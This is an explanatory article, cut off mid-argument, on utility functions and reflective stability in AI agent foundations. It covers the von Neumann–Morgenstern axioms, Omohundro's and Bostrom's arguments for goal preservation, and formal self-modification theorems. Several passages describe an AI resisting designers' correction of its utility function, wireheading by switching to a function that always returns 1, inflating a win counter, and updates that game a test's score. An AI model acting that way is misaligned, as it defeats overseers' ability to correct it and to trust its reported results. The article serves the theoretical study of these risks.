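# Utility functions, heuristics and subagents as carriers of stable values

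## What utility functions and reflective stability are

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected number. Philosophers and economists use utility functions to describe consistent choice under uncertainty. Researchers in agent foundations, the part of AI safety that studies idealised agents in the abstract, have also used them to explain how an agent that can rewrite itself might keep the values it started with. Wei Dai made the second point in a 2023 comment under *Review of AI Alignment Progress* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, where he called utility functions "the only reflectively stable carrier of value that we know of". The carrier of value is the part of an agent that determines what it pursues and how it judges its own future.

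Dai is a computer engineer who became known for his work in cryptography. His home page, *Wei Dai*, lists his writing on decision theory and AI safety, as well as b-money, a scheme that would let people using untraceable pseudonyms pay each other and enforce contracts without outside help. He has also worked for years on metaphilosophy (roughly, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress), the main subject of his interview in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*.

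He was answering the blogger Peter McCluskey, whose *Review of AI Alignment Progress* (2023) took stock of a year's work on getting AI systems to do what people want. One plan had been to give an AI a utility function that promotes human values. McCluskey kept having trouble with this plan because he could not fit his own values into a utility function. Most human values shift with circumstances. A few of his seemed fixed enough to be terminal values, things wanted for their own sake, but he ended up confused whenever he tried to convince himself that he would never want to change one of them. He felt "deconfused" after rejecting utility functions "in favor of values being embedded in heuristics and/or subagents".

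A heuristic is a rule that prompts an action in certain situations without ranking all outcomes, such as taking an umbrella when the sky is dark. A subagent is a part of an agent that one can describe as having its own preferences. For example, one part of a person sets the alarm for a six o'clock run, and another part wants to stay in bed when it rings. For details, McCluskey pointed to the post *Why Subagents?* and to several posts on shard theory, which treats values as learned influences on decisions, each active only in some contexts. He expected that the AIs people want to create would probably hold their values in the same way.

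Dai did not dispute this as a description of people. He replied that LessWrong's writers had discussed humans' lack of a utility function since the site began, but had usually framed it as a problem. He was worried about what happens later, under self-modification, when an agent changes its own values, decision rule or code, or builds a successor to act in its place. A smoker who takes a drug to kill the craving is modifying herself in a small way. An agent has reflective stability if it would choose to keep its values or decision rule when able to examine and change itself. Someone who keeps promises, and on reflection would not want to become a person who breaks them, is reflectively stable in that respect, while someone who puts off every unpleasant task but would drop the habit if she could is not. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* gives another example of values that reflection unsettles: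 many philosophically inclined teenagers go through a nihilist phase, though it quickly ends.

Dai argued that an agent with a utility function would want to preserve it and to build more agents with the same one, a claim that rests on an older argument about goal preservation. About agents with other kinds of value, he said only that nobody knows what they will want in the long run. One worked-out example of another stable carrier would overturn that claim. Later in the thread he made a stronger claim, that an AI that learns its values in the shard way is "not reflectively stable", which needs an argument that his first comment does not contain. He opposed giving an AI a fixed utility function in anything like current circumstances. His complaint was that people had a reason for thinking about utility functions, and that the approach McCluskey liked had not yet addressed it.

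### From preferences to numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from preference, a comparative attitude. To prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok is to consider Cardiff more desirable or more choice-worthy. If an agent can rank a finite set of options from worst to best, with ties allowed, then any utility function whose numbers rise along the ranking will represent it.

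Numbers of this kind, called ordinal utilities, show only the order of the options, not how far apart they are, so they can't be used to compare gambles. For example, a 50–50 gamble between options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one between options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Renumbering the top option from 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of the four options unchanged, but it raises the second gamble's average to 5, which puts it ahead of the first.

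Lotteries supply the missing distances. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a given probability. Suppose an agent ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff. Offer it a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the agent finds the lottery exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If this happens at a chance of 3/4, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale. Setting $u(\text{Amsterdam})=0$ and $u(\text{Cardiff})=1$ gives

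$$u(\text{Bangkok}) = \tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac34\cdot 1=\tfrac34.$$

The endpoints are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set to 1 and Cardiff to 5, Bangkok gets 4, and the new function is $4u+1$, where $u$ is the original. For the same reason, the numbers do not allow comparisons between people. Two travellers with identical functions might feel very differently about Cardiff, with one loving it and the other finding it only the least bad option.

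### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The holiday calculation assumed that the agent values a lottery at its expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility times its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that this assumption is justified when the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms. In the notation for these axioms, $A\preceq B$ means that the agent finds $B$ at least as good as $A$, $A\sim B$ means that it finds them equally good, and $pA+(1-p)C$ is the lottery that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise.

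1. Completeness: for any $A$ and $B$, either $A\preceq B$ or $B\preceq A$ (or both). An investor who can compare any two portfolios satisfies this, at least over portfolios.
2. Transitivity: if $A\preceq B$ and $B\preceq C$, then $A\preceq C$. A traveller who ranks Bangkok above Amsterdam and Cardiff above Bangkok also ranks Cardiff above Amsterdam.
3. Independence: if $A\preceq B$, then $pA+(1-p)C\preceq pB+(1-p)C$ for any $C$ and any $p$. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee likes a coin flip between tea and water at least as much as a flip between coffee and water.
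4. Continuity: if $A\preceq B\preceq C$, then for some $p$ the agent finds $pA+(1-p)C\sim B$. Many people deny that they would risk their lives for ten dollars, yet they would cross a street, at a tiny risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks all lotteries by the expected value of a single function $u$ on outcomes. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as in the holiday case.

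The "only if" has teeth, as a famous example from the economist Maurice Allais shows. Someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between 2,400 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34, and 2,400 dollars on the remaining 66. The second choice is the same except that those 66 tickets now pay nothing whichever option one takes. Many people choose the sure money in the first case and the shot at 2,500 dollars in the second. Cancel the 66 shared tickets, and the first choice requires

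$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500)+0.01\,u(0),$$

while the second requires the same inequality with the sign reversed. No assignment of numbers to sums of money can do both. These people violate independence, and many of them, on being told so, see nothing irrational in their choices.

The theorem does not imply that any actual agent, human or artificial, satisfies the axioms. It also does not imply that an agent that violates them will come to harm. That claim needs separate arguments with their own assumptions. The axioms do not limit what an agent may want, so a selfless agent and a greedy one can both satisfy them. The theorem takes the probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage proved a related theorem in 1954 for agents who have to supply their own.

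The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns a single preference ordering, which is its most important limit for Dai's claim. An agent that ranks Cardiff first on Monday and Amsterdam first on Tuesday can satisfy all four axioms on both days. So if utility functions do last, the theorem doesn't explain why.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness is probably the most important of the four axioms here, though it looks the least questionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case where it is doubtful, in which one policy makes two more people literate and another lets two more people reach the age of sixty. An agent might prefer neither policy, for one of two quite different reasons. It may be indifferent, which means it judges each option at least as good as the other. Or it may have a preferential gap, which means it judges neither option at least as good as the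 other.

Slightly improving one option will settle the choice if a person is indifferent, but can leave it unsettled if there is a gap. Someone who is indifferent between two identical train tickets will take whichever one comes with a dollar attached. Adding a dollar to the literacy policy, however, will settle the choice for hardly anyone who was torn before, although everyone would agree that literacy plus a dollar beats literacy alone.

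An agent with even one such gap has no utility function in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense. Call the policies $L$ and $S$, and the sweetened policy $L^+$. Suppose a function $u$ represented the agent. The agent has no preference between $L$ and $S$, or between $L^+$ and $S$, so $u(L)=u(S)$ and $u(L^+)=u(S)$. Then $u(L^+)=u(L)$, which contradicts the agent's preference for $L^+$ over $L$. A common solution is to represent the agent by a set of utility functions, each of which is one way of filling in the gaps.

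Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, call incomplete preferences "ubiquitous in ordinary life", even though standard treatments count anyone who has them as irrational.

Some economists would deny that the gap exists, because the theory of revealed preference defines a preference as a pattern of choice. The agent has to choose something, so its preferences are automatically complete. Even then, no utility function can represent them, because an observer who calls the torn agent indifferent must record $L\sim S$ and $S\sim L^+$ together with a strict preference for $L^+$ over $L$, which violates transitivity. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, so the agent can pick an option without having judged it at least as good as the alternative.

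### Carriers and descriptions

There is a much cheaper way to get a utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, consider an agent's policy $\pi$, meaning the rule that picks its next action given everything it has done and observed so far. Define a utility function $u^\pi$ that awards 1 at each step where the latest action is the one $\pi$ picks, and 0 at every other step. Utility in their setting never exceeds 1 per step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the weight of later steps. An agent that follows $\pi$ therefore collects

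$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which is the most that any agent could collect (10, if $\gamma=0.9$). So every policy whatsoever is optimal for some utility function. A robot that turns left at every junction is a flawless maximiser of the function that rewards turning left, and a robot that alternates left and right does just as well by another.

A similar trick works if the utility function scores outcomes, such as a week in Cardiff, rather than the robot's actions, as $u^\pi$ does. The Allais chooser becomes consistent again if we relabel "nothing" in the first gamble as "nothing, plus regret at having turned down 2,400 dollars". If the description of an outcome may include any difference at all, expected utility theory rules out no behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two responses. The first is to restrict which differences may count, and the second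 is to accept the result and use the theory only to organise a description of what an agent believes and wants. The second response would leave Dai's claim without content, because if every agent has a utility function, there are no other carriers of value to contrast it with.

So the claim has to be about utility functions that help produce the agent's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that one can take utility and probability as basic and derive preferences from them, or take preferences as basic and derive the numbers. Dai needs something like the first approach. A program that computes the expected utility of each move and plays the highest can't choose without its utility function. The left-turning robot would drive the same way without $u^\pi$, because that function exists only in an observer's description of the robot.

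The difference shows up when someone offers the robot a software patch that would make it turn right. A utility function fitted afterwards assigns 1 to whichever choice the robot's code made, so we can't use it to predict that choice. We can predict the choice of an agent that uses its utility function to judge its own future, because it works out what the patched version would do, scores the result with its current function, and accepts only if the score goes up. In Everitt and colleagues' formal model, the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates the future with its current utility function, so merely having a utility function is not enough.

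Their model counts it as self-modification when a humanoid robot plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, or when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer. It doesn't count ordinary learning, because a program that gets better with experience is still following one fixed rule from histories to actions. Similarly, McCluskey observes that human values mostly vary with the environment, but a person who wants company in one town and solitude in the next may still be acting on the same rule. Such variation doesn't show that values held in heuristics are reflectively unstable. That depends on how the agent responds to an offer to rewrite its heuristics, and a rule like "take an umbrella when the sky is dark" doesn't determine whether the agent would accept.

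## Why an agent with a utility function would keep it

An agent that uses a utility function to judge its own future will nearly always refuse an offer to replace that function. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He described this as one of several "drives", meaning tendencies that such systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts them.

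### Judging new goals by the present ones

Most actions affect a limited part of an agent's future, but a change to its own software affects everything it does from then on. A chess program that finds a faster way to search for moves will play every later game better, but a rewrite that slightly alters its goals can spoil all those games, judged by its current goals. So a capable system will think hard before rewriting itself, as Omohundro (2009) said in the conference talk transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, and it will first want a detailed model of its own workings.

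Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many chess games as possible against good players. Suppose someone tries to change the function so that the robot values checkers too. The robot predicts that the new function would lead it to spend time on checkers and play less chess. Its present function gives nothing for checkers, so it scores that future lower than one in which the function stays the same. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) concludes that the robot would resist the change. The robot need not value the function itself, because protecting it is a means to winning chess games, just as buying chess books is.

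In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls this goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its final goals if it still has them later, which gives it a reason now to prevent changes to them. This applies only to final goals, so the chess robot should still drop an opening it usually plays as soon as it learns that the opening loses.

Bostrom considers goal-content integrity more fundamental than survival, at least for software. A program that can copy itself exactly has little reason to protect any particular computer, as long as something with its goals survives. He also finds the word "drive" misleading, because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to file one. The chess robot likewise refuses as a result of planning, so we can rely on its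 refusal only as far as it plans well.

The best-known illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and appears in Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does and expects that he would murder people if he took it. He regards that as bad, so he refuses. He might be content with the killings after taking the pill, but he makes the decision using the values he has before taking it.

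Arbital makes the same argument about a machine that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. If the machine stopped wanting paperclips, there would be fewer of them, so by default it won't make that change. But this requires the machine to understand how its code affects the world. Even then, it may want stable preferences and lack the skill to rewrite itself safely.

### Making the goals explicit

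Omohundro also argued that a system that starts without an explicit utility function has a reason to spell out its goals, which its designers may have buried in a complicated algorithm. If the system can foresee the effects of its actions, it will realise that its later versions will rewrite themselves too. Those rewrites will serve its present goals only if the later versions know what the goals are. If the goals stay implicit, in Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books might acquire the goal of burning them, through a mutation or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist.

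Spelling out the goals also means deciding how they trade off. A robot meant to play both chess and checkers has to choose between them whenever it acts, and a utility function is one way to record how much each is worth. Omohundro adds that an agent whose preferences don't fit any utility function can be exploited, though that claim needs its own defence. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) draws the sweeping conclusion that self-improvement causes systems to converge on the architecture of von Neumann's expected-utility theory.

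This argument is much more speculative than the one about the chess robot. If a system's code already implies that one game of chess is worth two of checkers, writing the ratio down will help to preserve it. But the code may imply no ratio, and the system may just play whichever game someone last mentioned. In that case, writing down a ratio gives the system a new value. Its present goals don't determine which ratio to pick, so the wish to preserve them can't explain which one it ends up with.

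### A model in which actions change the agent

Everitt and colleagues turned the argument for goal preservation into theorems and found that it fails for some versions of the utility-maximising agent. In the usual model, an agent takes an action at each time step $t$, such as moving a knight, and receives a percept $e_t$, such as a description of the new position. The action changes the world but never the agent.

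Their model gives each action a second part:

$$a_t=(\check a_t,\;u_{t+1}).$$

Here $\check a_t$ is the ordinary action in the world, and $u_{t+1}$ is the utility function the agent will have at the next step. In another version of the model, the second part is the agent's next policy, $\pi_{t+1}$. An agent that wants to stay as it is picks its current function or policy again. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers by letting it make essentially any modification at any time, so if the agent still keeps its goals, they aren't stable merely because it lacks the opportunity to change them.

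The utility functions in the model score only what happens in the world, so they don't penalise an agent for rewriting itself. Everitt and colleagues could have made their agents stable by penalising every modification, but this would have assumed the conclusion. It would also have ruled out useful changes, such as making the agent compute faster while leaving its behaviour essentially the same.

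What the agent does depends on how it values the future. Write $h_k$ for the record of world actions and percepts up to step $k$, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, as before. Everitt and colleagues compare three formulas for the value of an action at step $t$:

$$\text{Hedonistic:}\quad Q^{\text{he}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{Ignorant:}\quad Q^{\text{ig}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

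$$\text{Realistic:}\quad Q^{\text{re}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

The formulas differ only in the subscripts on $u$ and on $\mathbb{E}$, the expected value. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with $u_{k+1}$, the function it will have adopted by then, while the other two agents score every step with $u_t$, the function they have now. Under $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}$, the agent predicts the future as if its present policy will keep choosing all its actions, whatever changes it makes to itself. Under $\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}$, it predicts that each action will come from the policy it has by that time.

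### The chess agent's choice

Suppose an agent is about to play 100 games of chess. Its utility function gives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and we can ignore discounting. In Everitt and colleagues' version of the example, the agent submits its moves as text and discovers a bug. Typing a certain command instead of a move replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose the agent expects to win 60 games if it keeps its utility function but only 5 if it switches, because it would then have no reason to prefer good moves to bad ones.

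| Agent | Who it expects to choose its moves after a switch | How it scores the games after a switch | Value of keeping | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | The altered agent | 1 per win | 60 | 5 | Keeps its function |
| Hedonistic | The agent as it is now | 1 per game | 60 | 100 | Switches |
| Ignorant | The agent as it is now | 1 per win | 60 | 60 | Indifferent |

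All three agents start with the same utility function, but only the realistic agent has a reason to keep it, because it judges the future by its current utility function and correctly predicts how it would act if that function were changed.

The realistic agent protects the way it ranks plans, but it doesn't object to change in general. If someone offered it a patch that would raise its expected wins from 60 to 70, it would compare 70 with 60 and accept. It would even accept a new utility function that gave half a point per win, because this function ranks all plans in the same order and so leads to the same moves.

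### What the theorems add

The hedonistic agent's choice doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Everitt and colleagues show in Theorem 14 that always choosing the function that returns 1 is optimal for any hedonistic agent, because it yields the maximum value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. This holds even if the agent has a realistic forecast of how badly it will play. The chess agent would then foresee winning just 5 games, but would still count all 100 as successes. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether the agent, once it has switched, would care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores or wouldn't mind being turned off.

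Theorem 15 covers the ignorant agent, whose forecasts leave out how a self-modification would affect its later choices. If two plans contain the same actions in the world but one also includes a self-modification, the agent values them equally. (The theorem assumes that the available policies don't themselves react to past modifications.) Such an agent has no desire to change its goals, but it won't try to avoid changing them either, and it might damage its own circuitry by accident.

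The positive result, Theorem 16, assumes that an agent's first policy, $\pi_1$, is optimal by the realistic formula. Every policy the agent later adopts will then also act optimally, as judged by the original utility function, $u_1$, in every situation the agent actually reaches.

The proof is by induction on time steps. The first policy acts optimally at step 1 by assumption. Suppose the policy at step $t$ acts optimally and picks $\pi_{t+1}$ as the next policy. If this were a bad choice, then after some percept $\pi_{t+1}$ would act worse than $\pi_1$ would, as judged by $u_1$.

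Compare picking $\pi_{t+1}$ with making the same move in the world and picking $\pi_1$. The move is the same, so the immediate utility and the chances of the various percepts are the same too. After the troublesome percept, $\pi_{t+1}$ does worse than $\pi_1$, and after every other percept it does no better. Since the agent gives every percept some chance of occurring, it follows that

$$Q^{\text{re}}_1(\check a_t,\pi_{t+1})<Q^{\text{re}}_1(\check a_t,\pi_1).$$

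So the policy at step $t$ had a better action available, which contradicts the assumption that it acted optimally. The next policy must therefore also act optimally, and the same reasoning applies at the step after that. In the chess case, suppose a new policy would reduce the agent's expected wins by two, but only after a reply that its opponent makes one time in a hundred. The expected loss is 0.02 wins, which is tiny but enough to rule the policy out if everything else is equal.

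Everitt and colleagues themselves call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by the original utility function, since the realistic formula is just a way of writing down that function's expected value. The theorem is more informative about ties between options. Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but the same is true for ignorant agents, for which doing something disastrous can be equally optimal. Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal policy for a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, however it breaks ties.

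The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and it does not address whether the original function was any good. If the designers made a mistake in $u_1$, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

The utility function also has to value the intended outcome itself rather than a record of it. Omohundro points out that if the chess robot's function rewards a high number in an internal register that counts its wins, the robot does best by its current utility function if it increases the number directly and ignores chess. A function that rewards actual wins gives it no such reason. For this reason, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper on the goals of advanced AI, sets aside agents that only maximise reward and considers utility functions that value states of the world.

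### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

The realistic formula has the current utility function built in. Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a more general conclusion, that almost any capable agent will protect its goals because doing so helps to achieve them. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that this doesn't follow. In their view, an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so it isn't neglecting a required means to any goal it has. Instrumental rationality (choosing suitable means to one's ends) therefore doesn't forbid abandoning the goal.

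In one example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. Suppose she spends the first day painting and doesn't press the button. She is working towards her goal that day, and by the time she stops on the second day, she no longer has it. Southan and colleagues argue that she is never instrumentally irrational.

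A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and can see that the wall won't be blue unless she goes on wanting it. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. But he thinks the failure to achieve it doesn't count against the agent, because it comes only after the agent has lost the goal.

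In the formal model, the two sides disagree about whether Marian's first-day goal should be used to score the second day. If she is a realistic agent, it is, and she presses the button because a blue wall scores higher than a half-painted one. The critic is right about agents of this kind. But calling Marian irrational whatever kind of agent she is assumes that having a goal includes judging the whole future by it, which Southan and colleagues deny. They don't predict that AIs will drop their goals, and Southan allows that there may be other reasons to expect AIs to keep them. Their objection therefore weakens the claim that any rational agent must preserve its goals, but it doesn't affect Theorem 16.

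Gallow makes a more modest general claim in *Instrumental Divergence*, using decision theory to find that when an agent's basic desires are picked at random, instrumental rationality is biased towards choices that preserve those desires. This bias makes stability more likely but does not guarantee it for any particular agent.

### Building successors

Dai's claim also covered the agents that an agent builds. Suppose the chess agent can retire and leave its 100 games to a new machine. The agent expects 60 wins if the machine shares its utility function, and 5 if the machine values every result equally. These are the same numbers as before, and a realistic agent compares them in the same way. In Everitt and colleagues' model, an action selects the policy that will act next, and the calculation is the same whether that policy runs on the old computer or a new one. Arbital accordingly gives the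 same rationale for protecting one's utility function and for creating only agents with similar ones.

For the same reason, a ban on self-modification wouldn't achieve much. Omohundro imagines designers who give an AI a revulsion to changing its own code. If a change would serve its goals, the AI could still build a proxy agent to run the altered code.

An agent that works alongside a successor it has built also has to consider whether it can trust that successor. Copies protect an agent's goals against accidents, because losing one copy is no longer a catastrophe. Omohundro still expects each copy to go on protecting itself, since it will be more certain of its own commitment to the utility function than of the others'. A builder doesn't always need a successor that shares all its values. The chess agent could safely use a program that only solves endgames. But a difference in utility functions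 becomes harmful to the builder's goals when the successor will make wide-ranging decisions without supervision.

### Agents with no single standard

The argument depends on the agent having something like the 60 and the 5. An agent with a utility function has such numbers, at least in principle, because it can score any future that a modification would lead to. An agent whose values lie in heuristics may not have them. For example, a rule about taking umbrellas assigns no score to a future in which the agent has lost the rule.

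An agent made of subagents can have several conflicting standards for judging a change to its values. If the person who set her alarm for a six o'clock run were offered a pill that removes her wish to stay in bed, the part of her that wants to run would accept because it expects more runs, while the part that wants to sleep would refuse because it expects less sleep. Both parts would be following Omohundro's argument, since each judges the pill by its own current standard. Her choice would depend on which part is in charge when the offer comes, or on how the two settle their disagreements, and the argument for goal preservation does not cover either.

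A preferential gap can make an agent's values unstable even if the agent has no separate parts. Someone torn between helping people to read and helping them to live longer might get the chance to become a person who cares only about helping them to read. If she has a preferential gap between the future that would result and the one she would otherwise have, she can accept or refuse without going against any of her preferences.

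None of this shows that such agents would lose their values. Gandhi is the standard example of goal preservation, and nobody has shown that he had a utility function. To refuse the murder pill, he only needs to foresee the murders and regard them as bad, which doesn't require a ranking of all possible outcomes. The runner would refuse it too, since both parts of her would presumably object. A utility function, used realistically, also gives an agent an answer to every other offer, including those on which a person's values conflict.

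## When utility functions fail to stay fixed

The chess robot keeps its utility function because it expects to win fewer games with any other. But an agent can sometimes score higher on its current function by replacing it. Omohundro described three such cases in his 2008 talk, all of which arise because an agent has to store its function physically.

### When a change pays

A utility function can refer to its own stored copy. Omohundro imagined an agent whose utility is the total time during which its stored utility function returns zero. This agent does best by replacing the stored function with one that always returns zero. Omohundro thought the example obscure and doubted that anyone would want to design such a system.

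A utility function can also take up so much memory that the agent benefits from deleting the parts it never expects to use. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) mentions an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once the agent has proved the conjecture, it can delete the half of its function that applies if the conjecture is false. It will go on making the same choices, so this is hardly a change of values.

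In the third case, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, an agent might deter attackers by adding a term to its utility function that values revenge, even when revenge leaves it worse off, and letting its rivals see the new function. Miller and colleagues extend this idea to promises, bargaining and blackmail. They expect an AI to change its function when it believes the change will produce better results by its old function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe the function.

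In one of their examples, an AI promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. To put numbers on this, suppose the AI makes paperclips, Alice's help would gain it 100 paperclips, and giving the reward would lose it 10. Once Alice has helped, the AI has no reason to lose those 10 paperclips, so it won't give her the reward. Alice foresees this and doesn't help. Now suppose Alice can see the AI change its utility function to include a large penalty for breaking promises. She helps, the AI gives her the reward, and it ends up 90 paperclips ahead by its original utility function.

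A realistic agent would therefore accept the change. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the world responds only to the agent's actions and never to its code. The AI may not need new values to win Alice's trust, however. If its decision rule already made it keep such promises, and Alice could see that, she would help anyway. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport point out in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that updateless agents, which act on the policy they would have chosen before learning anything, should not need commitments.

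It is hard to predict which changes would help an AI. A paperclip maximiser that expects enemies could visibly make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make them out of spite, and each one would count as a success under its original utility function. But a visible inability to lie can backfire. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the AI can lie, attackers learn nothing from what it tells them, so they take the safer option of raiding only the fields. If it can't lie, it will tell them the castle is strong whenever that is true, so they can infer from its silence that the castle is weak and destroy it.

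A series of such changes can also lead an agent to an outcome its original function would have rejected. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each changes its function to give equal weight to both products. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. Peace would allow so many extra thumbtacks that accepting scores higher on their equal-weight functions, so both allies agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips, although it chose both changes freely. It could have protected itself by allowing later changes only if its original function also approved of them, but then its ally would have had less reason to trust it.

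Miller and colleagues go further and argue that, under extreme competition, AIs would give up nearly all of their original goals. Their scenario has many AIs with equal technology and scarce resources, where even a slight disadvantage is fatal and the AIs can't agree to compete less. Each AI would then have to devote more and more of its utility function to influencing the others, until the survivors all had almost the same function. This conclusion relies heavily on the assumptions, since an AI far more powerful than its rivals would have no reason to make these changes.

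### Small errors in choosing

All the agents so far choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps Everitt and colleagues' model but lets the agent make small mistakes. This agent, called an "ε-optimiser", picks an action whose expected discounted value is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of the best available action. In the earlier chess example, a perfect agent rejected a new policy because it would lower expected wins by 0.02, but an agent with $\varepsilon=0.05$ might adopt it.

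Suppose the agent's first choice is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. That choice includes the policy that will act next, which chooses the policy after it, and so on. If the policy in charge at step $t$ will lose an amount $\delta$ from then on, the agent at step 1 counts this loss as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$, because it discounts the future. All it needs is for $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ to be no more than $\varepsilon$. The expected loss from step $t$ onwards can therefore be as large as about

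$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where the second term is simply everything there is to lose.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound starts at 0.01, passes 1 at about step 45, and reaches its ceiling of 10 at about step 67. Tětek and colleagues give an example that comes close to the bound, in which an agent can earn 1 or 0 at each step and replaces its policy every time. With these values, its policies earn 1 at each of the first 66 steps and 0 forever after. Measured from step 1, this plan is less than 0.01 worse than the best possible one, so an ε-optimiser may adopt it even though the agent does nothing useful from step 67 on.

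By its own standards, the agent has made only a tiny mistake. But the result matters if its designers care about the distant future and added discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

A perfect chooser with a slightly wrong utility function does much better in the long run. If its function is off by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, it might undervalue the best action by 0.01 and overvalue a worse one by 0.01, and so lose 0.02 per step. Its total loss is at most

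$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}=0.2,$$

and this doesn't grow, because the agent keeps acting on the same slightly wrong function. The bound for the careless chooser is lower at first but overtakes this one at about step 30. Slightly wrong beliefs also do limited damage. If the agent's probabilities for what it will observe next are off by at most 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65, however long it runs. So at least in this model, an agent that will rewrite itself many times has more to fear from sloppy choices than from a small error in its utility function.

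These are all worst cases. Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every imperfect agent will decay like this, and their model includes nobody who could correct one that does. They also limit the size of the errors without considering how likely each error is. Random errors might partly cancel out, but the agent in the example makes the mistake that does the most damage.

Errors can also build up when an agent uses a test to judge each change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of updates that each raise a program's test score while making the program worse. For example, a program might solve ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes one of the slow answers fast and breaks another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the program can solve only five tasks instead of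 ten. A longer time limit would expose the loss, but an agent that relied on the original time limit would approve all five updates, even if it still wanted to solve as many tasks as possible.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A cautious agent might therefore demand a proof that a successor is safe before building it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve building very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, obstructs the most straightforward way of setting this up.

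Suppose a parent agent and its child both reason in the same formal system $T$, a set of axioms and rules of proof. The child will take an action only if it has proved in $T$ that the action is safe. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The parent knows that the child will have $\Box\,\text{Safe}(a)$ for any action $a$ it takes. To approve the child, it has to get from there to $\text{Safe}(a)$, so it needs to accept

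$$\Box\,\text{Safe}(a)\rightarrow\text{Safe}(a)$$

for every action the child might take.

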